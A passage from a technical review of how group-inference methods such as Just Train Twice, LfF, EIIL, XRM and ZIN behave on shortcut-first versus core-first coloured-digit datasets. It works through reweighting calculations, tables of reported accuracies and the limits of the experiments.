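| yes | yes | 0.6375 | majority | majority |
| yes | no | 0.1125 | minority | majority, mislabelled |
| no | yes | 0.2125 | majority, mislabelled | minority |
| no | no | 0.0375 | minority, mislabelled | minority, mislabelled |

Shape matches the label on 75 percent of the examples and colour on 85 percent. The example matters for methods that use early errors because the same picture with the same label can be a correctly labelled minority example in one problem and a mislabelled majority example in the other (last two columns).

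Lin and colleagues give two processes that produce this table. Each draws half of the data from one environment and half from another.

In the first process, shape is the core feature. The shape is drawn at random, and the label is set equal to it with probability 0.75. The colour then matches the label with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second.

In the second process, colour is the core feature. The process picks a colour at random and sets the label equal to it with probability 0.85. The shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second.

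In both processes, the feature drawn last depends only on the label, so the share of each kind of example is a product of two probabilities. For instance, both features match in the first environment of the first process with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The full check is:

| Process and environment | Both match | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape core, environment 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
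| Shape core, environment 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| **Shape core, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| Colour core, environment 1 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Colour core, environment 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| **Colour core, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

Anyone who knows which environment each example came from can tell the processes apart, because the core feature matches the label equally often in both environments, while the cue matches it more often in one than in the other. Pooling the data hides this difference because it removes the record of which environment each example came from.

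The first process describes Coloured MNIST (CMNIST), a standard benchmark in research on invariant learning. The second describes MCOLOR, which Lin and colleagues built. At test time, the spurious cue in each dataset matches the label on only 10 percent of the examples, while the core feature is as reliable as in training. A classifier that follows shape scores 75 percent on CMNIST and 10 percent on MCOLOR. One that follows colour scores 10 percent on CMNIST and 85 percent on MCOLOR. Networks generally learn colour before shape, so CMNIST is shortcut-first and MCOLOR is core-first.

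This trade-off applies to every classifier. If the core feature is right on every image whose shape and colour point to different labels, the correct label for such an image in CMNIST is the wrong one in MCOLOR. For a model of this type, Alavi (2026) proves in *Peel, Don't Whack* that any classifier's accuracies on these images under the two processes add up to 100 percent.

### Why the theorem holds

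Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to any pooled distribution in which the cue is related to the label. For any such distribution, a different core feature and cue, with suitable random noise, can generate exactly the same inputs and labels. The new core feature contains at least part of the old cue.

The proof rests on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. Write $x_v$ for the core feature, $x_s$ for the cue and $y$ for the label. Then

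$$P(x_v,x_s,y)=P(x_s)\,P(y\mid x_s)\,P(x_v\mid y,x_s)$$

The right-hand side describes a way to generate data by drawing the old cue first, then a label that depends on it, then the old core feature, which depends on both. Lin and colleagues define the core feature as the direct cause of the label, so the old cue is the core feature here. If the core feature has several components, the proof swaps just one of them for the cue.

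The theorem holds for unlimited data and for every algorithm, because an algorithm that receives only inputs and labels receives the same data under both processes. One process can still be more plausible than the other. For Waterbirds, the alternative process picks a background, uses it to determine the label and then adds a bird to match. People find this implausible only because they know what "waterbird" means, and that knowledge isn't in the images or the binary labels.

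Methods that work without group labels therefore use an assumption from outside the training data. Just Train Twice, LfF and EIIL assume that the first model relies on the spurious cue. Learning speed distinguishes colour from shape, but it does so in the same way in CMNIST and MCOLOR, so it cannot show which one is the core feature.

### What repeating the errors does

The calculation below shows what Just Train Twice would do with Lin and colleagues' table. It needs only the four shares and does not appear in their paper.

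If the identification model follows colour, it gets 15 percent of the examples wrong, namely those on which only shape matches (0.1125) or neither feature does (0.0375). On CMNIST, these errors are exactly the minority examples. On MCOLOR, they are exactly the mislabelled examples, and only a quarter of them belong to the minority, the same proportion as in the whole training set.

Now count every error $k$ times. The share of the total weight on which colour matches the label becomes

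$$\frac{0.85}{0.85+0.15k}$$

Shape matches the label on 75 percent of both the errors and the other examples, so its share stays at 0.75 for every $k$. Which feature the final model follows can be worked out from a result of Alavi for logistic regression on features that are independent once the label is known. Each feature's influence on the output is the logarithm of its odds of matching the label, so when two features disagree, the model follows the one with the higher odds. The odds are 3 to 1 for shape and $0.85/(0.15k)$ to 1 for colour, so the model follows shape once $k$ exceeds about 1.9. At about 5.7 colour carries no information, and beyond that point the model does better to treat colour as evidence for the opposite label. Above 17, this reversed colour cue outweighs shape.

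| $k$ | Weight on which colour matches | Final model follows | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | colour | 10% | 85% |
| 3 | 65% | shape | 75% | 10% |
| 10 | 36% | shape | 75% | 10% |
| 20 | 22% | reverse of colour | 90% | 15% |

The figure in the last row is 90 percent only because colour predicts the wrong label for nine out of ten test examples. If colour were unrelated to the label at test time, the same model would score 50 percent.

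When $k$ is between 1.9 and 17, the procedure repairs the model on CMNIST and ruins it on MCOLOR, with the same data and the same error set. Ordinary validation accuracy would lead the user to pick $k=1$ in both cases, because the colour model scores 85 percent on fresh examples from the training distribution and the shape model scores 75 percent. Worst-group accuracy settles the choice, but only after someone has decided which feature defines the groups. If colour defines them, worst-group accuracy is 0 for the colour model and 75 percent for the shape model. If shape defines them, the figures are 85 percent and 0.

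EIIL has the same difficulty. When its reference model follows colour, EIIL puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Shape matches the label on 75 percent of the examples in each environment, so an invariant learner keeps shape whether or not it is the core feature. This fits the test accuracies Lin and colleagues measured for EIIL, 67 percent on CMNIST and 18 percent on MCOLOR.

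### A core feature without label noise

MCOLOR is a harsh case because 15 percent of its labels contradict the core feature. Every repeated error is further evidence against colour. If the recorded label instead always agrees with the core feature, as Ye and colleagues assumed for the birds in Waterbirds, a first model that relies on the core feature errs only where it misidentifies that feature, for instance because the bird is tiny or half hidden.

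Suppose the model misreads 3 percent of the examples, and that minority examples are no more common among them than elsewhere. If the final model reads the images no better than the first one did, the earlier calculation still applies, with 0.97 and 0.03 in place of 0.85 and 0.15. In general, if the first model misreads a share $\epsilon$ and the correlation strength is $s$, the cue overtakes the core feature at

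$$k=\frac{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}{s/(1-s)}$$

With a cue that matches the label 75 percent of the time, the threshold rises from 1.9 to 10.8. But with a cue that matches 95 percent of the time, as in Waterbirds, the threshold is only 1.7, so a small error set offers little protection by itself.

The better reason to expect less harm is that the final model may learn to recognize the half-hidden birds, since it trains for longer and trains on each difficult image $k$ times with a correct label. If it does, the core feature agrees with the label on all of the weight, whatever $k$ is. A wrong label, by contrast, contradicts the core feature however well the network recognizes birds, so the network can only memorize the example or rely less on the core feature.

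Repeating difficult images doesn't correct the spurious correlation, though. If the bird isn't visible at all, the background is the only evidence in the image, so repeating such images trains the network to use it.

### Ignoring the fastest-learned feature as a default

Pezeshki and colleagues accept the theorem and write that it applies to their own method, XRM. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM tends to replace that example's label with the mistaken prediction. Both networks then rely more and more on whatever they learned first. At the end, XRM puts the examples that either network misclassifies in one environment and the rest in another.

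XRM needs no group labels, even for choosing its settings, because it picks the settings that lead to the most replaced labels. That number depends only on inputs and labels, so its expected value is the same on CMNIST and MCOLOR. Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM does better than ERM when shape is the core feature and worse when colour is. They write that a user with only the training data is "at a loss of whether to apply ERM or XRM".

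They defend XRM as a tool for problems where the user wants the model to ignore the fastest-learned feature. They argue that this feature is often a shortcut and that more complex patterns are more likely to hold up in other settings. The extra information is thus the user's judgement that the dataset is shortcut-first. Using XRM by default assumes that datasets are usually shortcut-first. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how often real datasets are core-first, not on the theorem.

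### Adding a variable that tracks the environment

Lin and colleagues propose to collect something more about each example, such as when or where someone took the photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that uses this auxiliary variable $Z$ to divide the data into $K$ environments. It then looks for features that work equally well in all of them:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\;R(\omega,\Phi)+\mu\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

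Here $\Phi$ selects features, $\omega$ is a classifier that all environments share, and $\omega_k$ is one tailored to environment $k$. $R$ is the average loss, $R_k$ is the part from environment $k$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term is how much tailoring reduces the loss. It is zero if the selected features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Maximizing means finding the division into environments that makes this reduction largest.

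Success depends on two conditions. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the loss of the best possible prediction of the label from $X$:

- For every division $\rho$, knowing the environment adds nothing to the core feature: $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$.
- For every spurious feature, some division exists in which knowing the environment does help: $H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C>0$.

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are sufficient and that each is necessary.

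CMNIST satisfies both if $Z$ is the true environment. The best loss from shape alone is 0.811 bits with or without $Z$. From colour alone it is 0.610 bits without $Z$ and 0.595 with it. The difference is small because colour is only slightly more reliable in one environment than in the other. A model that uses both features has a loss of 0.511 bits and a saving from tailoring of just 0.012, so shape alone wins only if $\mu$ is above about 24. (These figures follow from the table of shares and are not in the paper.)

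A simulation shows what happens when a condition fails. The core feature matched the label 80 percent of the time everywhere on a square map. The cue matched it 99.9 percent of the time in one half of the map and 80 percent in the other, so its reliability changed along one coordinate only. The worst accuracy over four test environments depended on what ZIN used as $Z$:

| Auxiliary variable | Condition that fails | Worst test accuracy |
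|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | none | 77.3% |
| The coordinate along which the cue changes | none | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | second | 16.8% |
| The inputs | first | 26.0% |
| The inputs and labels | first | 58.9% |

ERM reached 16.6 percent, so using the wrong coordinate gave almost no benefit. The last row concerns any method that constructs environments from the training data, and Lin and colleagues count EIIL among these. If $\rho$ can depend on the label, it can put all examples labeled 0 in one environment and all examples labeled 1 in the other. The relation between every feature and the label, including the core feature, then changes between environments.

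A user of ZIN therefore has to know something about how $Z$ relates to the label. A variable that directly causes the label, or that the label causes, breaks the first condition. In a test on satellite data, models trained on other continents had to recognize types of land cover in Africa. Location worked better as $Z$ than climate did (66.1 against 62.5 percent accuracy), which Lin and colleagues explain by noting that climate is directly informative about land cover. In their experiment on celebrity portraits, the label was whether the person smiles and the cue was gender. ZIN raised worst-case accuracy from 47.6 to 67.3 percent with seven other annotations as $Z$, but the first condition probably doesn't hold exactly, because one of these annotations was "high cheekbones" and a smile lifts the cheeks.

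Nobody can check that condition from the data, because it refers to the unknown core feature. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) raises this objection and adds that for graphs, such as molecules, auxiliary variables are often missing or expensive. It instead assumes that the same feature has the stronger correlation with the label in every environment. CMNIST and MCOLOR both satisfy this assumption, but the cue is the stronger feature in both environments of CMNIST and the weaker one in both environments of MCOLOR. A user therefore still has to know whether the cue is the stronger or the weaker feature.

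Even true environment labels are sometimes not enough to identify the core features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study linear models with Gaussian data and measure how much the environments differ in their effect on the spurious features. If that difference is zero, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one of their settings, halving the difference quadruples the number of examples needed. They also construct cases where an exhaustive search finds the core feature from a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can, provided that a related problem is as hard as they assume. This last result concerns worst cases, so it is weak evidence about typical datasets.

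### Comparing two datasets

A second dataset can play the part of the second environment. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, present a method called GIC that needs comparison data in which the groups occur in different proportions. It trains a classifier whose output $\hat y_s$ is a guess at the cue, by maximizing

$$I(y;\hat y_s)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\,\big\Vert\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\big)$$

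The first term, the mutual information between the guess and the label, favours features that predict the label in the training data. The second term measures how much the relation between the guess and the label differs across the datasets, and it is zero for a core feature.

Labelled comparison data can distinguish CMNIST from MCOLOR. Suppose the spurious cue is unrelated to the label in that data. In CMNIST, colour matches the label half the time, while shape still matches it 75 percent of the time. In MCOLOR, shape matches the label half the time, while colour still matches it 85 percent of the time.

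Han and Zou also allow unlabelled comparison data, and replace the missing label with the network's internal summary of each input. In the two-bit example, the unlabelled images would show that something had changed, but not which feature was responsible. Shape and colour point to the same label on 67.5 percent of the training images. If the cue is unrelated to the label in the comparison data, they do so on 50 percent of the comparison images, whichever feature is the cue. GIC did nearly as well without comparison labels on the benchmarks, including CMNIST (71.7 against 72.2 percent worst-group accuracy). In CMNIST, however, the cue also predicts the label better than the core feature does, so the first term already favours it.

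When no comparison data exist, Han and Zou build a comparison set from the training data by drawing equally from an ERM model's errors and its correct answers. This brings back the assumption that the comparison was meant to replace. If the ERM model follows colour, colour matches the label on half of the constructed set and shape matches it on 75 percent, so GIC would treat colour as the spurious cue on MCOLOR as well. Han and Zou note that when the two datasets have the same group proportions, the second term might push the classifier towards either kind of feature at random, and they saw more variable results in that case. They also used validation group labels to decide when to stop training the final model. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.3 to 80.1 percent.

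Edits that change the suspected cue but leave the label correct, such as a new background behind the same bird, also give information about which feature is core. Alavi analyzes training on such edits when an automatic validator filters them. To separate valid edits from invalid ones, the validator must already contain information about what the label refers to, because recolouring a digit is valid in CMNIST but invalid in MCOLOR.

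### When a varying feature is worth keeping

All of these replies aim to find the feature whose relation to the label varies and remove its influence. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, argue that removing it can be a mistake when the environment affects the label directly. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the same X-ray can get different labels in different hospitals. In general, no summary of the image then has the same relation to the label in every hospital, and a method that requires one may discard useful information.

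Their alternative fits one shared predictor plus a random shift for each environment, and averages over possible shifts to make predictions in a new environment. They tested it on coloured digits where colour really did affect the label, by an amount that differed between environments. Among the methods they compared, theirs came closest to the best achievable accuracy in every test environment, including those where the effect of colour was reversed. Their goal is good average performance in new environments drawn from the same population as the training ones, whereas worst-group accuracy measures performance on the group where the model does worst.

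The choice of goal matters for CMNIST too. If future environments resemble the two in training, a model that uses colour will be right 85 percent of the time and one that uses shape 75 percent. Colour is the better feature to use as long as it matches the label more than 75 percent of the time on average. Shape is the right answer on the test set because colour matches the label only 10 percent of the time there. So even a user who knows which feature varies also needs some idea of how much it will vary after training.

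## Experiments that exchange the label and the cue

CMNIST and MCOLOR contain the same kind of coloured digits and differ only in which feature stays reliable at test time. Researchers have built such pairs in two ways. Nam et al. changed the labels, using the digit as the label in one dataset and the colour in the other. Lin et al. and Pezeshki et al. kept the training distribution and changed only the test set. Networks learn colour sooner than shape, so making colour the core feature turns a dataset where they learn the spurious cue first into one where they learn the core feature first.

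### Malignant and benign bias

Nam and colleagues paired each of the ten digits with its own colour. In the training set, 99 percent of the images had the paired colour and the rest had one of the other nine. In the same way, they paired ten kinds of object in photographs with ten types of image damage, such as fog, pixelation or JPEG compression. A second set of photographs used other kinds of damage, mostly noise and blur. They trained some ordinary networks to predict the digit or object and others to predict the colour or damage, then tested them on images in which every combination was equally common. For comparison, they trained the same networks on data without the correlation.

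| Images | Core feature | Spurious cue | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Digits | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Photographs, first set | object | damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Photographs, first set | damage | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Photographs, second set | object | damage | 21.07% | 79.65% |
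| Photographs, second set | damage | object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

The definitions of malignant and benign bias compare the last two columns. A bias is *malignant* if the model does worse on the unbiased test images after training on biased data than after training on unbiased data, and *benign* otherwise. The definition has no threshold, and the networks that classified damage lost about one percentage point, so "benign" here means nearly harmless.

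These terms describe the accuracy of the trained model, whereas "core-first" describes the order of learning. Nam and colleagues connect the two by plotting the training loss of majority and minority examples separately. When the bias is malignant, the majority's loss quickly drops towards zero, while the minority's loss rises at first and starts to fall only when the majority's is near zero. When the bias is benign, the two curves are almost indistinguishable from the start, so a method that identifies minority examples by their high early loss would barely be able to tell them from majority examples.

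Besides changing how hard the core feature is to learn, the exchange also changes which feature is more reliable, because in these datasets the core feature always matches the label and the cue matches it 99 percent of the time. When colour is the core feature, it is both easier to learn and more reliable than the digit, so either advantage could explain the benign result. In the malignant direction, the digit was more reliable but colour was easier to learn, and the network relied heavily on colour.

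Nam and colleagues never ran LfF in the benign direction. In their LfF experiments, the label was always the digit for coloured digits and the object for damaged photographs. Their tests on ordinary photographs also used cues that hurt the baseline, such as gender as a cue for hair colour.

LfF would probably do little harm on their benign datasets, though this is only a prediction. Both of its networks would soon learn to detect the colour and assign nearly all the probability to the right label. An example's weight would then depend on the ratio of two tiny losses, with no reason for the minority to get more weight than the majority. The datasets also contain no wrong labels for the method to amplify.

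In an appendix to the same paper, Nam and colleagues varied what they call the difficulty of the bias, always with the digit or the object as the core feature. For the digits, they reduced the standard deviation of each colour across images from 0.05 to 0.005, and accuracy after ordinary training stayed between 49.7 and 51.0 percent. For the first set of photographs, they changed the severity of the damage. Accuracy with ordinary training fell from 35.4 percent at the mildest level to 22.7 percent at the most severe, and accuracy with LfF fell from 52.1 to 41.4 percent.

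Severe damage is easier to recognize, but it also makes the object harder to recognize, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Nor does the experiment get close to a benign bias, since ordinary training stays far below 80 percent even at the mildest level. At that level, LfF appears to give no benefit on minority images alone (43.8 percent, against 44.2 for ordinary training), but these figures are inconsistent with the overall scores. Nine tenths of the unbiased test images are minority images, so a model that classifies 44.2 percent of them correctly must score at least 39.8 percent overall, not 35.4.

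### The same training distribution, two test sets

Lin and colleagues ran group inference methods on CMNIST and MCOLOR, two datasets that exchange the label and the cue. They trained ERM, LfF and EIIL without environment labels, and IRM with them. As an upper reference, they also trained a model on the core feature alone.

| Method | Environment labels | Training accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Training accuracy, MCOLOR | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
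|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | no | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| IRM | yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | no | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

EIIL beats ERM by 53 points on CMNIST and loses to it by 62 on MCOLOR. LfF gains 7 points and loses 6.

These numbers are easier to compare after converting them to a common scale. Let $c$ be the share of images with conflicting features on which a model follows colour, and suppose it always gives the obvious answer when shape and colour agree. Accuracy then changes in a straight line from the score of a pure shape model ($c=0$) to that of a pure colour model ($c=1$):

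$$\text{CMNIST: }0.75-0.65\,c\qquad\qquad\text{MCOLOR: }0.10+0.75\,c$$

Solving for $c$ gives two independent estimates for each method:

| Method | $c$ from CMNIST | $c$ from MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93% | 93% |
| EIIL | 12% | 10% |
| LfF | 83% | 86% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 13% | 100% |

(The paper does not include the conversion.) The three methods without environment labels behaved almost identically on the two datasets, as the impossibility theorem predicts. Only IRM adapted to the core feature, because only IRM had information that distinguishes the datasets.

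The conversion also explains why EIIL loses far more than LfF on MCOLOR. A method that uses only the pooled data loses about 1.15 points on MCOLOR for every point it gains on CMNIST, the ratio of 0.75 to 0.65. EIIL collapses on MCOLOR because it removes the influence of colour. LfF loses little there because it changes little, which is also why it helps little on CMNIST.

Both methods can start from the same errors: the minority examples on CMNIST and the mislabelled examples on MCOLOR. EIIL puts these examples in a separate environment, where colour always predicts the wrong label. Its invariant learner penalizes this reversal, which pushes the model to ignore colour.

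LfF has no such penalty. It only changes how much each example counts, and the result depends on how large the weights become.

In the experiment of Lin and colleagues, the network doesn't seem to have learned much about shape from LfF's weights. Its training accuracy was about 77 percent, well below the 85 percent it would have reached by using colour alone. If the network treats training and test images alike, its training and test accuracies imply that it followed colour on about 89 percent of the images where shape agreed with colour and about 85 percent of those where shape disagreed. Shape therefore made almost no difference, and LfF mainly made the network less reliable at classifying by colour.

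### LfF and the reverse of colour

Creager and colleagues had earlier tried LfF on CMNIST. With the default setting, $q=0.7$, it reached 90.0 percent accuracy on the test set but only 15.0 percent on the training set. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75 percent, because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit. The network had instead learned what they call an "anti-color" classifier, which predicts the opposite of the label that usually goes with the colour in training. Colour matches the label on 85 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the test images, so this reversed rule scores 15 percent in training and 90 percent in testing.

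The loss of LfF's biased network $f_B$ can account for this. Suppose $f_B$ uses only colour. The odds that colour matches the label are 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.7 to 1, and cross-entropy would train the network to predict just these odds. Under GCE, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best odds as

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}\approx 324\quad\text{at } q=0.7$$

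So $f_B$ becomes 99.7 percent sure of the label that colour suggests. Its loss is 0.003 where colour matches the label and 5.8 where it doesn't. If the debiased network $f_D$ is still undecided between the two labels, its loss is 0.69 everywhere, and the weights are 0.004 and 0.89. Each error of $f_B$ then counts about 200 times as much as a correct answer. In the earlier reweighting calculation, the reverse of colour outweighed shape once an error counted more than 17 times as much.

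The process also reinforces itself, because as $f_D$ learns the reversed rule, its loss rises on the images where colour matches the label, and these images lose still more weight. This account is an inference from LfF's formulas; Creager and colleagues report the accuracies and identify the rule.

They also tried values of $q$ close to zero, where GCE turns into cross-entropy. Training accuracy was then 96.6 percent and test accuracy 30.6 percent. No rule based on shape and colour can get more than 85 percent of the training labels right, so this network must have memorized individual images. By the calculation above, shape should win with cross-entropy, because each error of $f_B$ counts about four times as much as a correct answer. But that calculation leaves out memorization, which evidently mattered here.

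The anti-colour classifier would score 15 percent on MCOLOR. The 74.2 percent that Lin and colleagues measured therefore does not show that LfF is generally safe on core-first data. Two groups ran the same method on CMNIST and got test accuracies of 21 and 90 percent, from networks that used colour in opposite ways.

### XRM on four kinds of coloured digits

In CMNIST, the easier feature is also the more reliable one. To separate the two properties, Pezeshki and colleagues added two datasets in which shape matches the label 85 percent of the time and colour 75 percent. The core feature is shape in InverseCMNIST and colour in InverseMCOLOR. These two datasets have the same pooled training distribution as each other, just as CMNIST and MCOLOR do.

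They compared ERM with their own method, XRM. Each of its two networks trains on its own half of the data, with a loss that gives the classes equal weight, and also classifies the other half. At each step, the predicted label replaces an example's label with probability

$$\left(p-\frac1C\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to its prediction. With two classes, this is $2p-1$, which is 0 for a network that is undecided and 0.8 for one that is 90 percent sure. Testing each network on the other half matters because a network can memorize the minority examples that it trains on, but not those it never trains on.

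After training, XRM goes back to the recorded labels to sort the examples into two environments. It then groups them by label and environment and trains the final model with group DRO.

The table gives test accuracies, and the fourth column assumes that both networks follow colour.

| Dataset | Core feature matches label | Cue matches label | Examples that the networks get wrong | ERM | XRM with group DRO |
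|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | shape, 75% | colour, 85% | 15% of the data, all minority | 37% | 71% |
| InverseCMNIST | shape, 85% | colour, 75% | 25% of the data, all minority | 67% | 82% |
| InverseMCOLOR | colour, 75% | shape, 85% | 25% of the data, all mislabelled | 75% | 40% |
| MCOLOR | colour, 85% | shape, 75% | 15% of the data, all mislabelled | 85% | 57% |

XRM is better on both datasets where shape is the core feature, and ERM is better on both where colour is. Changing which feature matches the label more often affects the size of the gap but not which method is better. A user who knows only that the cue is the less reliable feature, as in InverseCMNIST and MCOLOR, therefore cannot tell which method to use.

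On MCOLOR and InverseMCOLOR, the wrong labels are exactly those that contradict colour, so XRM unintentionally corrects them when it replaces labels with the network's colour-based predictions. XRM undoes this correction when it returns to the recorded labels, and group DRO then trains the model to fit the wrong ones. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that an earlier method, CrossSplit, uses a similar signal for the opposite purpose. CrossSplit treats a confident mistake on held-out data as a sign of a wrong label and corrects the label, while XRM treats it as a sign of a minority example. Either interpretation can be right, depending on the dataset.

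The size of the gaps is less certain than their direction. Converting the accuracies as before shows how often each model followed colour when the features conflicted:

| Training distribution | Core feature | ERM follows colour | XRM's final model follows colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST and MCOLOR | shape | 58% | 6% |
| CMNIST and MCOLOR | colour | 100% | 63% |
| InverseCMNIST and InverseMCOLOR | shape | 24% | 4% |
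| InverseCMNIST and InverseMCOLOR | colour | 100% | 46% |

In the experiment of Lin and colleagues, a method without environment labels gave nearly the same share on both members of a pair, but here the shares differ widely. The reported variation for XRM is only one or two points of accuracy, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Something in the training must have differed between the runs. Pezeshki and colleagues choose settings for their main benchmarks from ten random combinations, and choosing separately for each coloured dataset could have caused the difference. In their benchmark experiments on CMNIST, ERM scored 10.0 percent on the worst test group, the same as a classifier that used only colour would score.

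As a result, the 57 percent score on MCOLOR probably understates the risk. An XRM run that scores 71 percent on CMNIST follows colour in only 6 percent of conflicts. The same final model would score about 15 percent on MCOLOR.

ERM's 75 percent on InverseMCOLOR is fragile for a similar reason. Shape is the more reliable feature in the training set, so a model that fitted the training distribution as well as possible would follow shape in every conflict and score 10 percent on the test set. ERM did well because the network learned colour and did not go on to rely on shape. On InverseCMNIST, which has the same pooled data, ERM followed shape in about three quarters of the conflicts. If it had done the same on InverseMCOLOR, it would have scored about 26 percent.

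### When the first model settles on the more reliable feature

EIIL can fail in the opposite way, because its reference model may learn the cue first but rely on the core feature by the time the user freezes it. Creager and colleagues produced this failure on CMNIST by changing the amount of label noise. Shape was always the core feature, and colour matched the recorded label on 85 percent of the training images throughout. Colour predicts the recorded label better than shape when 25 percent of the labels are wrong, as in the standard dataset, but worse when less than 15 percent are wrong.

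| Share of wrong labels | Test result |
|---|---|
| above 20% | EIIL matches or beats IRM with the true environments |
| 10 to 20% | EIIL is worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| below 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

When few labels are wrong, ERM learns shape. Suppose 5 percent are wrong and the reference model follows shape perfectly. Its errors are then the mislabelled examples, which EIIL puts in their own environment. Shape always matches the label in one environment and never in the other, while colour matches it 85 percent of the time in both. An invariant learner would therefore discard shape and keep colour, which is the MCOLOR failure with the roles of the features exchanged.

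Creager and colleagues confirmed that the reference model was responsible by replacing it with a hand-written rule that uses only colour. EIIL then worked at every noise level. They also varied how much the reference model relied on the spurious feature in a regression problem without images, and EIIL found useful environments only when that reliance was high.

A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows the same change with two equally complex features. The core feature and the cue were each a single number that tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The core feature matched the label equally often in both halves of the data, while the cue matched it 99.9 percent of the time in the first half and less often in the second. In one of the test environments, the cue matched the label only 10 percent of the time. The table gives the lowest accuracy over all test environments.

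| Core feature matches label | Cue matches label, average | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL raised the worst accuracy in every setting except the one where the core feature was clearly more reliable than the cue, where it lowered the worst accuracy by 40 points. When the two were equally reliable, it raised the worst accuracy slightly but lowered the average over the test environments from 68.7 to 50.8 percent. Lin and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the first stage, because nothing guarantees that its model relies on the cue alone. The results fit that explanation, since the more the first model uses the core feature, the more of its errors come from labels that contradict the core feature, and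 the more the second stage penalizes the wrong feature.

If the network learns the cue first, stopping early can keep the first model relying on the cue. XRM's label replacement serves the same purpose. XRM did well on InverseCMNIST, where shape is the more reliable feature, perhaps because its two networks kept relying on colour. But neither measure helps when the core feature is easier to learn. On MCOLOR, stopping early gives a model that relies even more on the core feature.

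### Just Train Twice in this design

None of the four papers tests Just Train Twice with colour as the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues include the method only in their comparison on standard benchmarks, and Lin and colleagues discuss its assumption but do not run the method.

The first step of Just Train Twice, however, has been used in a test on CMNIST. The faster version of EIIL sorts examples into bins by the reference model's confidence. Creager and colleagues found that the model was confident about nearly every example, so only two bins contained any. The method therefore separated the model's errors from its correct answers, as Just Train Twice does. An invariant learner that used this split reached 69.0 percent on CMNIST, slightly more than the 68.4 percent for standard EIIL. Since MCOLOR has the same training distribution, the same procedure would produce the same split there,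 and the model's errors would be the mislabelled examples.

Just Train Twice would then repeat the mislabelled examples. By the earlier calculation, two or more repeats would lower its accuracy on MCOLOR to 10 or 15 percent, compared with 80 percent or more for ERM.

A user with validation images grouped by shape would notice the damage and go back to plain ERM. The danger is greatest for users who have no group labels, or who define the groups by colour because colour is usually the spurious cue.

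### Limits of the coloured digits

The CMNIST images in the experiments of Creager and colleagues are 14 pixels wide and have two colour channels. A network can identify the colour by checking which channel has nonzero values, but it has to combine many pixels to recognize a digit. Few pairs of features in real photographs differ that much in difficulty. The closer the two features are in difficulty, the more likely the first model is to use both, and then its errors are a mixture of minority and mislabelled examples.

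Real images also contain more than two features. On MCOLOR, a method that drops the fastest-learned feature leaves only the spurious digit. In a photograph of a bird, a model that stopped relying on an easy core feature such as plumage could turn to the background, but it could also turn to the shape of the beak, which is also part of the bird. In that case, the loss could be much smaller than on MCOLOR.

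Label noise is the most serious limitation of these experiments. In the datasets where researchers compared group inference methods in both directions, at least 15 percent of the labels contradict the core feature. Colour is also so easy to read that, once a network has learned it, practically all its errors on MCOLOR come from wrong labels rather than difficult images. The experiments therefore test only mislabelled examples, although difficult images can also end up in the error set on a core-first dataset. The ten-colour digits of Nam and colleagues have no added label noise, but the only core-first results on them are for ordinary training. Running LfF, EIIL and Just Train Twice on those digits with colour as the core feature, and then adding wrong labels a few percent at a time, would show how much of the damage on MCOLOR comes from the noise.

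## Experiments that vary how hard the cue is

Swapping the roles of colour and shape turns a shortcut-first dataset into a core-first one but creates no intermediate cases. To study cases where a network learns both features at about the same time, researchers need datasets that let them adjust how hard each feature is to learn.

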